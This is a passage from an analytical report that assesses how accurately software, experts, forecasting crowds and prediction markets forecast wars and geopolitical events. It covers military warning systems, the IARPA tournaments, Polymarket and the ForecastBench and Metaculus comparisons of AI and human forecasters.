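Only four civil wars began during the test period, so most of the 286 "onsets" were probably months of conflicts already in progress. The model gave Senegal about a one-in-four chance of civil war the month before it began, Syria one in ten, and Nigeria and Libya even less. The team wrote that its predictions "leave a lot to be desired".

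*Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013), by the same group, showed how poorly slow-changing background data can forecast civil war. The paper used a well-known model, which Fearon and David Laitin had built to explain past civil wars, to forecast new ones from 2000 to 2009. When any risk above 10% counted as a warning, the model caught 15 of 33 onsets and raised 256 false alarms, a precision of about 5%. The worldwide model's precision was 86%. Its news data, which change from month to month, probably account for some of the difference, but much of it may come from an easier target, since the worldwide model also received credit for forecasting that a war would continue.

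### Days of notice and a 20% chance

The Global Information Dominance Experiments, which US Northern Command and its partner NORAD started in late 2020, applied pattern-of-life analysis to the forces of rival countries. When the number of cars in a car park or aircraft on an airfield changed, the software alerted staff so they could point another sensor at the site. After the third experiment, in July 2021, General Glen VanHerck, who led both commands, told a Pentagon press briefing that this could give days of warning instead of minutes or hours.

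VanHerck claimed a lead time but gave no figure for precision, because he described what the system could do rather than a set of alerts and their outcomes. He also said that much of the information already existed and that people were slow to get through it. If so, the software would mainly have shortened the delay before a commander learned of a build-up.

The newest system is RAND's Integrated Strategic Forecasting (ISF), which produces probabilities for written questions. RAND completed it in February 2026, according to The Economist. *Wall Street is gaining access to new catastrophe models* (Naik, 2026) reports that ISF draws partly on the pooled opinions of people who aren't experts in the subject.

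*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a paper from RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, describes a method of the same name, which the AI system probably follows. Planners first write several scenarios for the future, then identify the forces that would drive each one and the signs that it is happening. They turn the most informative signs into questions with definite answers, collect forecasts on them and revise the scenarios as the answers arrive. For a scenario in which Iran's government falls, one driver might be the loyalty of the security forces, and a question might be whether a senior commander will defect before a given date.

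The Economist asked RAND for an ISF forecast on Iran, and the system gave a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026. Many experts would have given a lower figure. The system had no classified intelligence, and nobody at RAND checked its inputs or its forecast, a step RAND staff would usually take for a government client.

The forecast concerns the fall of a government in a country already at war, so it isn't a forecast of conflict onset. It is also only one forecast. If the regime survives the year, a forecast of 20% will have a Brier score of 0.04 and an expert's forecast of 5% will have a score of 0.0025. Lower is better, so the expert will look more accurate even if 20% was the sounder judgement. About twenty independent questions of this kind would begin to separate the two. Three or more of the twenty events will happen 79% of the time if the true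 chance of each is 20%, but only 8% of the time if it is 5%.

Anthony Vassalo, who leads the work at RAND, calls ISF "the better crystal ball". Neither The Economist nor Naik reports a track record to support this. RAND does have a track record for human forecasters. Its crowd-forecasting programme, now closed, gathered 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 participants, and RAND has archived the 298 questions it scored, with a table of the most accurate forecasters. Putting the same questions to ISF would be a fair test only if RAND could keep the answers out of the system's training data. New questions would avoid that problem.

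### A negative verdict in April 2025

Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy concluded in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (2025) that no AI system could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints. Their review, written for an American research group and one at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, drew on recent studies and interviews with officials, academics and companies. They did not test any system themselves.

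Balakrishnan and colleagues give two main reasons, the first of which is scarce and inconsistent data. Weather forecasters can learn about cyclones from the many ordinary storms, but wars do not resemble ordinary diplomacy so closely. Most conflict datasets contain hundreds of samples at best, and the researchers would like records of tens of thousands of conflicts and other unstable episodes. Wars between states could never supply that many. Even if every year since 1946 had matched the 2025 record of eight active interstate conflicts, the total would be 640, counting continuing wars again each year. The researchers propose filling the gap with synthetic data from simulations, but a simulation can only produce wars that follow its designers' assumptions.

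The second reason is that wars depend on individuals, who may act on impulse or hide their plans. Good classified intelligence often fails to reveal what a leader will do. A crisis can also start with someone no agency is watching, such as the fruit seller whose self-immolation triggered the Arab Spring.

They expected AI to be more useful in two narrower jobs, tracking signs of risk and working out what might follow a shock. They compared this to a forest fire, where software can monitor the tinder and predict the fire's path without predicting when someone will strike the match. Some interviewees doubted that AI would ever identify the moment a conflict begins. Others questioned whether country risk scores tell policymakers anything new, since policymakers already know, for example, that Niger is less stable than Denmark.

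Balakrishnan and colleagues are more positive, saying Raven Sentry demonstrates the "clear advantages" of AI in forecasting. Their source is a magazine article about the system, so they add no new measurement to Spahr's undefined 70% figure.

They also thought that far more capable general AI, which some experts expected within two or three years, could change their conclusion. AI has advanced very quickly since then. A stronger model can read far more about a leader, which may help with the second obstacle, but it can't increase the number of past wars available to learn from. In May 2026, Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme still distrusted every model on new conflicts.

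Companies claim to have done better. Verisk Maplecroft, a risk consultancy, released a war index to clients in late May 2026 and said the index would have put the chance of war in Iran at 66% in early January. The model was trained only on data up to 2022, so it hadn't learned from the war, but its makers knew about the war when they ran the test. Naik does not report how many other countries would have scored 66% or more.

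Verisk's older model has a better claim to have made its forecasts before the events. The company says that since October 2023 it has correctly predicted six of seven government collapses, including the removal of Maduro in Venezuela. That is a recall of 86%, again with no count of countries that received a warning and stayed stable. Verisk attributes the Venezuelan forecast to economic trouble and a history of instability, but US troops removed Maduro, so the risk score may have been right for a reason that had little to do with his removal.

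None of this changes the April 2025 conclusion about the systems governments and companies are known to use. Language models that answer forecasting questions are a separate matter, because researchers can test them directly against people.

### Judging a system from outside

Public evidence about military warning systems comes mostly from systems that use open data. Spahr could describe Raven Sentry in detail partly because its inputs were unclassified. A system that reads intercepted communications may forecast much better, but outsiders would probably never learn how accurate it was. The public record could therefore understate how well armies can forecast conflict.

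Selective release can make warning systems look more accurate than they are. AFCEA's *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest* opens with a successful ICEWS forecast of a possible political crisis in Paraguay, made three months before the country's parliament removed the president in June 2012. Mark Hoffman of Lockheed Martin, the company that ran the system, said the event had surprised many people. But a system that forecasts five kinds of event in 150 countries every month makes 9,000 forecasts a year, and some will seem to have foreseen surprising events.

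Failures also become public, but usually because a dramatic event exposes them, such as the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 or the defection that revealed the Soviet Union's RYaN programme, which looked for signs of a Western nuclear strike. Neither side publicises ordinary false alarms.

From 2012 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme that scored automated forecasts of protests, elections and disease outbreaks against thousands of real events. It measured precision, recall and how far warnings preceded the first news report. Warnings of civil unrest came eight days ahead on average. Forecasts of war can't be scored in the same way because wars are too rare.

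A warning that prevents an attack looks like a false alarm. The Raven Sentry software kept learning from new events, so an attack that US forces had prevented could lead it to classify the signs as harmless and weaken its next warning. Extra surveillance could have the opposite effect, by finding preparations near flagged centres that analysts would have missed elsewhere.

Published forecasts can also draw unwelcome attention to vulnerable people. The Economist suggests that this is why the UN's migration agency reduced the geographical detail in its April 2026 forecast of displacement in Somalia. Reducing that detail makes a forecast harder to check.

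A military unit could still compare software with people without putting anyone in danger. Each week, before opening the software's report, analysts would list the centres they expected insurgents to attack, with probabilities. The unit would keep both lists and a record of every patrol or air strike that followed, so that researchers could at least compare the lists' accuracy at centres where nobody had intervened. Withholding half of the software's warnings at random would give a cleaner result, because no response to those warnings could affect the outcome, but no commander should do that to a garrison at risk. Spahr mentions no such paired lists from Raven Sentry's ten months of full-time use.

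## How well experts, crowds and markets forecast war

The analysts who checked Raven Sentry's warnings left no public record of their own forecasts. But researchers have scored experts, volunteers and traders on political events for decades, and those scores are the standard that software has to beat. Human forecasts of war have been less accurate than the best forecasters' reputation suggests.

### Experts working alone

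For *The Ombudsman*, Green and Armstrong (2007) collected 106 expert and 169 novice forecasts of the decisions that parties would make in eight real conflicts. According to the publisher's summary, INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, the experts were right 32% of the time and the undergraduate novices 29%, while guessing would have scored 28%. Luck would typically shift the score of 106 guesses by about four points, so the experts' result is not evidence of skill.

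The test put specialists at a disadvantage, though. One case was a dispute between football players and their management, and another was a disguised version of a 1970s border dispute between Iraq and Syria. Disguising a case stops people from remembering how it ended, but it also stops an Iraq specialist from using what they know about Iraq. The study is good evidence that general experience of conflict helps little, but only weak evidence about how well a specialist can forecast when watching a real army assemble.

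Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, tracked political experts' forecasts for about twenty years. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, reports that the experts barely beat random guessing. Open-minded, self-critical experts did consistently better than doctrinaire ones, who forecast too much change. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, reports that Tetlock's experts were no more accurate in their own field than outside it. Because the start of a war is a change, doctrinaire experts probably predict war too often.

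The record of government analysts is harder to judge. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, by Friedman and Zeckhauser, reports that US intelligence agencies do not systematically check how accurate their estimates are. Mandel and Alan Barnes did check strategic intelligence reports in a 2014 study, and the results were fairly encouraging. *The oracle or the crowd?* (Schneider, Hadar and Bosler, 2017) cites their finding that the forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes.

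### The IARPA tournament

In 2011 IARPA began a four-year forecasting tournament among five university and industry teams. Each team asked many people to estimate the probabilities of world events and combined their estimates. IARPA's goal was to beat the plain average of a crowd by 20% in the first year and 50% in the fourth. Tetlock told Edge (2015) that his team, the Good Judgment Project, reached the fourth-year goal in the first year and stayed above it.

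These percentages refer to Brier scores, so if the crowd averages 0.20, a team that is 50% better averages 0.10. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* puts the project's margin over rival university teams at 30% to 70%. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, put it at 35% to 72% over all four rivals.

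Each year the project grouped the top 2% of its volunteers, called superforecasters, into teams. According to rough figures from AI Impacts, teams of ordinary forecasters beat the crowd by about 10%, prediction markets beat those teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. If these gains compound, a superforecaster team's Brier score would be 39% to 50% lower than the crowd's.

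The project's best method also relied heavily on arithmetic. It gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the combined probability away from 50%, a step called extremising. The reasoning is that if many people with different evidence each say 70%, their combined evidence justifies a higher figure. One way to extremise is to raise the odds to a power. For example, squaring the odds turns 70% into 84% and 10% into 1.2%. This usually helps because most unlikely events don't happen, but it would nearly erase a faint warning of a surprise attack.

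The tournament's scoring rule had the opposite effect on questions about whether something would happen by a given date. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Arb 2022), a research consultancy's review, explains that the rule averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days a question stayed open. An attack closes such a question early, so the average covers fewer days and a forecast made just before the attack counts heavily.

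An extreme case is a 100-day question about an attack that has a 10% chance of coming on the first day and otherwise never comes. The honest forecast on the first day is 10%, but a forecast of 92% has the best expected score, because the first day makes up only a hundredth of the score if no attack comes and the whole score if one does. Real questions are much less lopsided, but the rule still rewarded forecasters for overstating the risk of sudden events, so tournament forecasts of attacks may be too high.

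### Where the 30% claim comes from

The best-known claim about the tournament is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 30%. It first appeared on 1 November 2013 in David Ignatius's Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed*, which attributed it to an unnamed participant in the project.

Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and colleagues later found some support for the claim. They compared the project's forecasts with those from a prediction market on a classified network, open only to US intelligence analysts. On 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out that fewer than a fifth of these questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, so his figure may have come from other data.

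Goldstein's study did not test superforecasters separately. The winning method pooled a few dozen of them with many more ordinary forecasters, and the researchers chose it after seeing the results, though several other methods came within 2% of it. Arb attributes part of the gap to how the project combined forecasts. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of its forecasters' predictions did notably worse.

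A year later, a market made up only of superforecasters performed about as well as the winning method, so superforecasters would plausibly have beaten the analysts' market, but nobody compared the two.

The analysts' market may also have been a poor sample of expertise. Analysts chose which questions to answer, so some may have forecast outside their specialty. A commenter on Arb's review gave the hypothetical example of a specialist in the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the rouble. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) found that the same market was more accurate than written intelligence reports. But the reports did not give a numerical answer to each question, so five other analysts estimated the probability that each report implied.

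In Mandel's reanalysis, the five analysts' own forecasts, made before they read the reports, had an average Brier score of 0.194, compared with 0.188 for the market and 0.252 for the probabilities the analysts inferred from the reports. Analysts who forecast badly also inferred inaccurate probabilities, so the study may have measured the analysts' skill more than the accuracy of the reports.

The 30% claim therefore holds in a narrower form. Across a broad mix of questions, a carefully weighted crowd without secret information did about a third better than a small market of analysts who had it. Because this result is an average over all those questions, it isn't evidence about war in particular.

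### Newspapers against the stock market

Schneider and colleagues studied forecasts of whether organised violence would stop, rather than start. They examined 24 ceasefires between Israel and its opponents from 1993 to 2014, and counted each as a success if no more than 14 violent events followed in two weeks. A coder rated how optimistic the commentary in three newspapers was when each ceasefire was announced. For the market forecast, they used the share prices of an Israeli hotel company, Dan Hotels, and a defence company, Imco. They measured how far each share moved, relative to the wider market, in the days up to the announcement, and counted a rise in the hotel share or a fall in the defence share as a forecast of success.

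| Forecaster | Ceasefires forecast | Correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hotels share | 24 | 15 | 0.218 |
| Imco share | 24 | 14 | 0.222 |
| New York Times | 24 | 13 | 0.216 |
| Jerusalem Post | 21 | 13 | 0.267 |
| Haaretz | 18 | 12 | 0.249 |
| Always forecasting success, at the average rate of 67% | 24 | 16 | 0.222 |

Schneider and colleagues conclude that the stock market did better than the newspapers, but that neither was accurate enough. The last row, which is not in their paper, supports the second conclusion more than the first. Sixteen of the 24 ceasefires succeeded, so someone who forecast success every time would have been right more often than any newspaper or share. That forecaster would have needed to know the success rate in advance, but the comparison still shows that the newspapers and shares had little forecasting skill. The researchers also tried several companies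 in each industry and reported the one with the strongest results, which makes the market look more accurate than it was.

### How a market on a military strike works

In a prediction market, people bet directly on whether an event will happen. On Polymarket, a dollar buys one Yes share and one No share in a question such as whether the US will strike a country by 31 March. The winning share pays a dollar and the other pays nothing. People who think a strike is more likely than the Yes price implies buy Yes shares, which pushes that price up.

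Every contract has a written rule for deciding the outcome, and the wording can matter as much as the event. For example, a contract on missiles entering Israeli airspace does not pay out on news of a launch alone. After the event or the deadline, someone proposes a result, and anyone can dispute it within a set time. If someone does, holders of a digital token called UMA settle the dispute by vote.

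*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) compared the outcomes of 351 contracts with those implied by the first qualifying news report and found that they matched in 345 cases (98%). Odd rulings therefore seem uncommon, at least for events that a single report can settle. But a trader can still forecast a war correctly and lose money on the definition of an invasion, and people who vote on the ruling may have a stake in it. The price therefore partly reflects how traders expect the contract to be ruled on.

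### How accurate the markets have been

Polymarket reports that its prices are 90.4% accurate a month before a contract settles, counting a price as correct if it is on the right side of 50 cents. By comparison, someone who always guessed No would be right on 74% of its yes-or-no contracts.

Fan and colleagues instead started from 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that did happen, including strikes, ceasefires, sanctions and talks. They dated each event by its first public report and looked up the price of the most heavily traded contract before that report. For comparison, they did the same for 51 scheduled interest-rate decisions by central banks.

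| Time before the first report | Geopolitical events priced at 50 cents or more | Central-bank decisions priced at 50 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 43% | 98% |
| 1 day | 56% | 100% |
| 6 hours | 64% | Not given |
| 1 minute | 78% | Not given |

The average includes events that are easier to forecast than war. A day before the event, the median price was 97 cents for talks and meetings, but only 32 cents for the 49 military strikes. For 76 of the 208 events, the main contract opened less than a week before the event, so it could not have given a week's warning.

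These figures measure recall, so they don't show how often a high price was a false alarm. Fan and colleagues tested that on what they call ladders, which are sets of contracts on the same question with different deadlines. They compared each day's prices with what happened in the next seven days. An event followed within a week on 494 of 12,573 occasions, or 3.9%. When they set the warning threshold low enough to catch half of those 494 occasions, 26.5% of the warnings were right.

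That is the closest we have to a measured human standard for short-term warning. It implies a false alarm on about 5.7% of the occasions when no event followed, so a warning multiplied the odds of an event by about 9. The hypothetical alert system described earlier multiplied them by 18, so a real system that good would beat the traders, but nobody has yet shown that one exists.

The standard is approximate, because the ladders cover diplomacy as well as war and come from only 45 broad conflicts or disputes. Like tournament questions, they also don't test the harder step of noticing where trouble might start.

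People can also misread market prices. Estimating the chance of an event within seven days from the whole ladder of contracts with different deadlines gave a Brier score of 0.033. Always forecasting the average rate of 3.9% would have scored about 0.038, so the ladder's skill score against that baseline is roughly 13%. Using only the price of the contract with the next suitable deadline scored 0.062, much worse than the constant forecast, because that price includes the chance that the event happens after the seven days but before the deadline.

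### Too low before attacks, or too high in tense weeks?

A prediction market can be well calibrated and still have a low price before an attack. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of war in each of ten crises, and three end in war. The forecasts will look too low in a study that includes only those three crises, and too high in one that includes only the other seven.

The evidence is mixed on whether people's forecasts are too high or too low. According to Fan and colleagues, Thomas Chadefaux found in a 2017 study that bond investors tended to underestimate the risk of war and were surprised when it began. The five analysts in Mandel's reanalysis gave probabilities that were too high, an error that often comes from neglecting low base rates. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that prices for political events on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket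 tend to be too close to 50%. If the same is true of war contracts, those priced at 10 cents pay out less than one time in ten.

Traders' clearest weakness is judging dates. If a contract on a strike by March costs 20 cents and one on a strike by December costs 80 cents, the prices imply an 80% chance of a strike by December and, if one happens by then, a 25% chance that it happens by March (0.20 / 0.80). Economists read contracts on the removal of Saddam Hussein in a similar way in 2003. Fan and colleagues separated the chance of an event from its timing in 282 sets of contracts with different deadlines, and found that only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. The margin of error for the timing part included zero.

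Markets expected some events too late and others too early. For 42 events with usable ladders (sets of contracts with successive deadlines), prices one day before the event implied a date a median of 18 days too late. But of 180 contracts that expired shortly before an event and paid nothing, 35 had closed at 50 cents or more on some earlier day, as one on a US strike on Iran did in January 2026. Traders often recognised that an attack was likely without knowing when it would come. Movement data could help most with that timing.

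### Trading on secrets

Some people know in advance when a military operation will happen. In April 2026 US prosecutors charged an army master sergeant with using classified information about the Maduro raid to make about $410,000 in thirteen Polymarket trades. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes the case as the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. Prosecutors said traders had thought the events he bet on were unlikely at the time (The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*). At the trial in December his lawyer denied that he had used inside information (ABC News' *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro’s capture*, 2026).

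Fan and colleagues cite another suspicious case, in which six new accounts made about $1.2 million on bets placed in the hours before the February 2026 strike on Iran. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involved contracts with a deadline, where knowing the date is most profitable. It also cites a study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts that flagged 1,950 as possible insiders and found that about 3% of accounts were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer.

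A market price that rises because a soldier has seen the orders is informative, but it reflects a leak rather than a forecast. A government could also manipulate the price to mislead an enemy whose analysts watch it. An article in a US Army intelligence journal has proposed using such odds as indicators of security threats.

Leaks do not seem to explain the markets' general record. Fan and colleagues tested whether recent buying by new accounts, very large accounts or accounts with a history of good timing improved forecasts for the next one to three days. None of these signals added useful information to the current price. Insiders may be too rare for such a test to detect, or the price may already reflect their trades.

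Market prices from the last hours before an attack are the most doubtful evidence of forecasting skill. The share of events priced at 50 cents or more rose from 64% six hours ahead to 78% one minute ahead, possibly because of leaks, people watching flight trackers, or early reports that the researchers missed. Some traders may already have known about the attack by then, so comparing software with a price from several days earlier is a fairer test.

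## Direct comparisons of AI and human forecasters

Polymarket traders and the Raven Sentry software forecast different events, so their scores don't show which was better. Since 2019, several projects have attempted a direct comparison, which requires software and people to answer the same questions at the same time. None of the software they tested monitors airfields or ships. The earlier systems extrapolate series of numbers, and the later ones process text.

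### A paid crowd with statistical models

IARPA followed its tournament for human forecasters with the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which research teams combined people with statistical models. In *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) describe how their system, SAGE, performed in the second trial, from April to November 2019. The 398 questions covered topics such as battle deaths, piracy, flu cases, exchange rates and earthquakes. The forecasters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts.

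The researchers randomly assigned 547 people to three versions of SAGE. The first showed charts of past data on each question. The second added a forecast from a model that extrapolated the data, and the third also let users adjust the model. Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 of the questions. Another 538 people from the same pool used a separate site with no charts or models.

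SAGE's best official method had an average Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% better than the 0.3398 of the best method on the site without models. (This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, so on a yes-or-no question 0.3065 is equivalent to about 0.15 on the usual scale.)

Most of that gain may have had little to do with machines. SAGE's best method also used the forecasts from the other site, so it drew on 1,085 people, compared with the other site's 538. When Benjamin and colleagues applied SAGE's way of weighting people to the other site's forecasts alone, they got 31% of the improvement. Adding the forecasts of SAGE's own users raised that to 97%, and adding the models' forecasts supplied the rest. Some of SAGE's users had seen the models' forecasts, so the models may have contributed to the increase from 31% to 97%.

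On questions that the strongest model covered, the pooled forecasts of people who could see model forecasts scored 6% better than those of people who could not. Adding the model's own forecast to the pool improved the score by another 2% to 3%. Neither gain was statistically significant by itself. Only the more skilled forecasters benefited from seeing model forecasts, and the average user did not.

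On 153 questions, the models alone beat the average person and lost narrowly to the best-weighted crowd of people who had not seen the models' forecasts. The models and the crowd tended to do well on different questions (the correlation between their scores was only 0.3), so combining them could help. People with model output therefore probably did slightly better than either people or models alone, but the evidence is thin.

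Benjamin and colleagues say that models like SAGE's, which need a long series of numbers, are ill-suited to rare events. The models did badly even on questions about ACLED's counts of violence, because faults in the team's data system corrupted the numbers. The clearest benefit of including models was that a fixed number of people could handle more questions, because pools that included the models lost less accuracy when the researchers deleted some of the human forecasts at random.

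### When the model already knows the outcome

Most later studies used language models instead of models that extrapolate from numbers, but language models are hard to test on past events. A model trained on text written in 2023 has processed thousands of accounts of the invasion of Ukraine. If a researcher asks it to forecast, as of January 2022, whether Russia will invade, its answer may come from those accounts. This problem, called leakage, can also occur when a web search returns a page updated after the supposed date of the forecast.

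A small amount of leakage can distort a Brier score substantially. If a model has the answers to one question in ten in its training data, scores a perfect 0 on those questions and averages 0.20 on the rest, its overall score is 0.18. That is an apparent improvement of 10%, as large as SAGE's.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models for leakage on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, without web search or market prices. The four versions of Anthropic's Claude scored between 0.196 and 0.220 on events up to the end of 2024, and between 0.183 and 0.192 on events after June 2025. If the models had relied mainly on memory, the later scores should have been much worse.

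That result is less reassuring because, by the paper's own dates, three of the four Claude models had training data that ran past June 2025, in one case to January 2026, so some of the "later" events fell within their training periods. Only Claude Opus 4.1, whose training data ended in March 2025, was tested entirely on events after its training period. It scored 0.183, about 15% better than the 0.216 from always forecasting the average rate.

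Li and colleagues did find a sign that models remembered the outcomes of heavily traded questions. Prominent events were harder to forecast than obscure ones in the later period, but not in the earlier one. Wars are prominent events, so a test on famous past invasions is especially prone to leakage.

*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) used this older kind of test on GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, covering conflicts in the Horn of Africa and the Middle East between 2020 and 2024, with and without news and conflict data. Both models' training data included text from part of that period, and both models are now far behind current systems. According to *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say*, several papers claim that language models beat superforecasters, but they rely on questions that had already resolved, and many acknowledge leakage.

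Testing models on questions about future events ensures that they can't have already learned the answers, as the research group Epoch AI points out.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the main test that compares language models with superforecasters on unresolved questions. Each round has 500 questions, half of them "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software generates the other half, the "dataset" questions, from series such as share prices, interest rates and ACLED's conflict records. Competing systems can search the web and combine several models, but they work from text and published numbers and do not monitor movement.

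ForecastBench's human scores come from 39 superforecasters, who answered one round of questions in July 2024. In 2025 they still had a modest lead over the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that in April 2026 the superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index. A perfect score on that index is 100, and always answering 50% scores 50.

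By July the superforecasters had lost their lead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI was the first to pass them on market questions. Cassi's software breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall, and 17 systems were ahead of the superforecasters on an early ranking that used only dataset questions.

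A system that is "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters could be equally accurate, more accurate or less accurate. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google systems the figure was about 15%. The institute described these results as more consistent with parity than with a win for AI.

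### The 2024 baseline

Within days, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. In that round, the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they usually discuss them and revise them often. Teams beat individuals in IARPA's tournament, so the 2024 scores probably understate what superforecasters can do. The institute accepts that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and has planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

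A deeper problem is that the newer models and the superforecasters have not answered any of the same questions. Good Judgment's chief, Warren Hatch, raises this in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, and the institute confirmed it to him. For market questions, the benchmark compares the two groups indirectly, by subtracting the market's Brier score from each forecaster's. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 on the 57 market questions that have resolved (0.0830 against 0.1003). Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on a different and larger set.

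That method assumes that markets were about as hard to beat in 2024 as they are now. The comparison understates Cassi's performance relative to the human forecasters' if prices have become more accurate as trading has grown, and overstates it if they have become less accurate.

The human sample is also too small to show whether the superforecasters or Cassi are more accurate. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, estimates that the superforecasters' true margin over the market is between 0.0016 and 0.0354. Narrowing that range enough to detect the 0.0047 gap between them and Cassi would take about 740 resolved questions (57 × (0.0169 / 0.0047)²). Fewer would be enough if people and machines answered the same questions, which is a good reason to accept Hatch's proposal for such a contest. No AI company had accepted it when he wrote.

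### Copying the market price

Good Judgment's other main objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. For every market question, ForecastBench supplies the price from ten days before the forecast is due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, so it added almost nothing of its own.

Dominus worked out what a pure copier would score, using the leaderboard of August 2026.

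| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price supplied | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day the forecast was due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Copying market prices can't explain the top score, because even a system that looked up the latest price would have finished more than four points behind Cassi. The superforecasters had also seen the supplied prices, and one explained a forecast by saying that a market price of 36% seemed about right.

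The objection is much stronger against the other entrants. Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than they would have by submitting the supplied price as their forecast. In a stricter test of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the price on the due date. None was reliably better after a correction for the number of entries tested, which is needed because a few of the 527 would look good by luck.

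Dominus exempts Cassi and the superforecasters from that correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is fair for the superforecasters but more doubtful for Cassi, because the institute had singled out Cassi's system for topping the same leaderboard, largely on the same questions.

The table's first row matters most for a country that few people follow. Without a market price, the baseline models were hardly better than a coin toss. They lacked Cassi's research tools, so better-equipped systems would probably do better. But a high score on questions that come with a market price is poor evidence of skill on questions without one.

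The superforecasters' score also fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August, although their forecasts stayed the same. The index adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions, and that average rose. The margin over the market is therefore a better measure than the index score for comparing results from different months.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus gives bots and its professional forecasters, or Pros, the same questions in the same weeks, and hides the Pros' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. The bots use language models and news searches, not movement data. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions about events between January and May, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose the ten bots that did best on the other questions and compared their combined forecast with the Pros'.

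The head-to-head score is the average, over all questions, of 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability), using the probabilities each group gave to what happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column converts each score into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that the Pros rated at 70%.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 70% |
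|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The Pros still won in the spring, but the margin of error ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which includes a win for the bots. The Pros were ahead on 64% of the questions, but the bots nearly made up the difference by winning some of the others by more. The summer result was closer still, with a p-value of 0.935 (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 1 December 2026).

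In the spring, nine of the ten individual Pros outscored every bot, and in the summer four did. Adding more bots to a team did not help. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 because the weak ones made the combined forecast worse.

Good Judgment wrote in July that the Pros were winning every Metaculus tournament "by a large margin". That described the results up to 2025, but the spring analysis superseded it in September. Hatch also pointed out that Metaculus Pros are not Good Judgment superforecasters, which is still true. Metaculus tested good professional forecasters, but not the teams that Good Judgment considers its best.

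Bots and people compete as individuals in the Metaculus Cup, a smaller contest. A bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, behind two people, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup, with 661 points to 621 for the best human, and bots held five of the top ten places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported these standings and concluded that AI forecasters were close to top human performance. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that they could not compete. He works with Preseen, but the scores are public. Each Cup is scored on about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in any ranking.

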